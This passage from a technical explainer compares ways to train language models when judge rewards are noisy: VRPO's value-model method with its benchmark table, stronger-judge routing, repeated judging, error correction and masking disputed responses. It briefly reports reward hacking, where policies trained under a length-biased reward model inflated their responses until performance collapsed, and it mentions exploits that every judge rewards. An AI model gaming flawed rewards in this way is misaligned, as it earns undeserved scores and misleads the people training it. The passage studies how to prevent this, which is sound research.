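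### Absorbing noise in a value model

PPO trains a second model, called the value model, to predict the final reward at each token of a response. A token gets credit if it raises the prediction:

credit for a token = reward at that token + γ × next prediction − current prediction

A judge's reward arrives only at the last token, and the discount γ is usually close to 1. Each earlier token's advantage also includes credit for later tokens, which shrinks with distance. If it shrinks by 5% per token, an error in the final reward has less than 8% of its direct effect 50 tokens earlier. At that distance, the advantage depends mostly on the value model's predictions, which average over many past rewards. But a value model trained on biased rewards can learn the bias.

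*VRPO* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2026) uses two methods to make the value model less sensitive to noise. The first is an information bottleneck, which compresses the model's representation of the text and penalizes details that don't help predict the reward. The second is an additional training objective based on predicting words, which concentrates on the tokens that are most uncertain or surprising for the value model. This is meant to keep the model's representation tied to the meaning of the text.

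In the maths and science experiments, each training label was the most common of five sampled answers, so errors in the labels reflected the model's own mistakes. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.37% | 34.64% |
| GRPO | 14.41% | 35.19% |
| PPO | 20.60% | 34.55% |
| Dr. GRPO | 23.65% | 36.59% |
| VRPO | 25.08% | 38.14% |

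VRPO beat PPO by 4.5 and 3.6 points. This is the fairest comparison because both use a value model. Its lead over Dr. GRPO, which has no value model, was only about 1.5 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, that lead came entirely from one test, AIME 2024, where VRPO led by three questions out of 30.

The word-prediction objective seems to matter more than the bottleneck. In a separate experiment that used majority answers to the test questions as labels, the bottleneck alone averaged 38.52% on four maths tests, and adding the objective raised this to 42.41%.

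Zhu and colleagues also trained dialogue agents with a reward model that favoured long responses. Under PPO and GRPO, responses grew much longer and performance collapsed, while VRPO kept response length about the same. This is some evidence that VRPO helps when the reward has an exploitable error, but their report gives several different scores for the same experiment, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

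VRPO doesn't require a better judge or known error rates. However, it requires training and storing a value model, which GRPO doesn't use. Adding VRPO to a GRPO run also requires changing how the run computes advantages.

### When to repair and when to gate

The methods differ most in what the designer has to know beforehand.

| Method | What it needs | Added cost | Errors tested |
|---|---|---|---|
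| Routing to a stronger judge | A judge that is more accurate on the uncertain cases | Judge calls for 7% to 18% of pairs in training | A reward model's own errors on unfamiliar responses |
| Repeated judging | Errors that vary between calls | Five judge passes per attempt | A phone-agent judge's own errors, with a rule change at the same time |
| Error-rate correction | False-positive and false-negative rates, and a J well above zero | Labels on a fifth to a third of the tasks | Random flips and real evaluators; related method failed on wrong labels |
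| VRPO | A run that uses a value model | Training and storing that model | Majority-vote labels and a reward model biased toward length |
| Masking disputed responses | A second judge with different errors | One more judge call per response and the loss of disputed responses | Disagreement between two rubric judges |

None of these experiments compares repairing a score with masking it on the same disputed responses. Gupta and Joshi point out that researchers have tested most remedies against only one kind of error.

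A gate is still better when no source can score the doubtful responses reliably. In the citation study, for example, no single model was reliable on the disputed cases, so sending them to a third model could have replaced one doubtful score with another. If J on those cases is close to zero, masking them discards little useful signal, while dividing by J would magnify the noise.

Repairing the score also doesn't work once an audit has found an exploit that every available judge rewards. Repeated calls to the judges would return the same undeserved pass, and the correction would only rescale it. If an answer key is wrong, the designer should drop the question until someone fixes the key.

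Repair is better than masking when the policy needs to learn something from the disputed responses. In the earlier example of the dangerous dose, training on a reliable third verdict would discourage the advice, which masking can't do. The software can also combine the two approaches by sending disputed responses to a stronger judge and masking only those it can't settle. In the audited RaRE runs, the judges disagreed strongly on about a quarter of the responses, so a step with 512 responses would require about 130 extra calls. The designer should first check the stronger judge against human labels on a sample of disputed responses.
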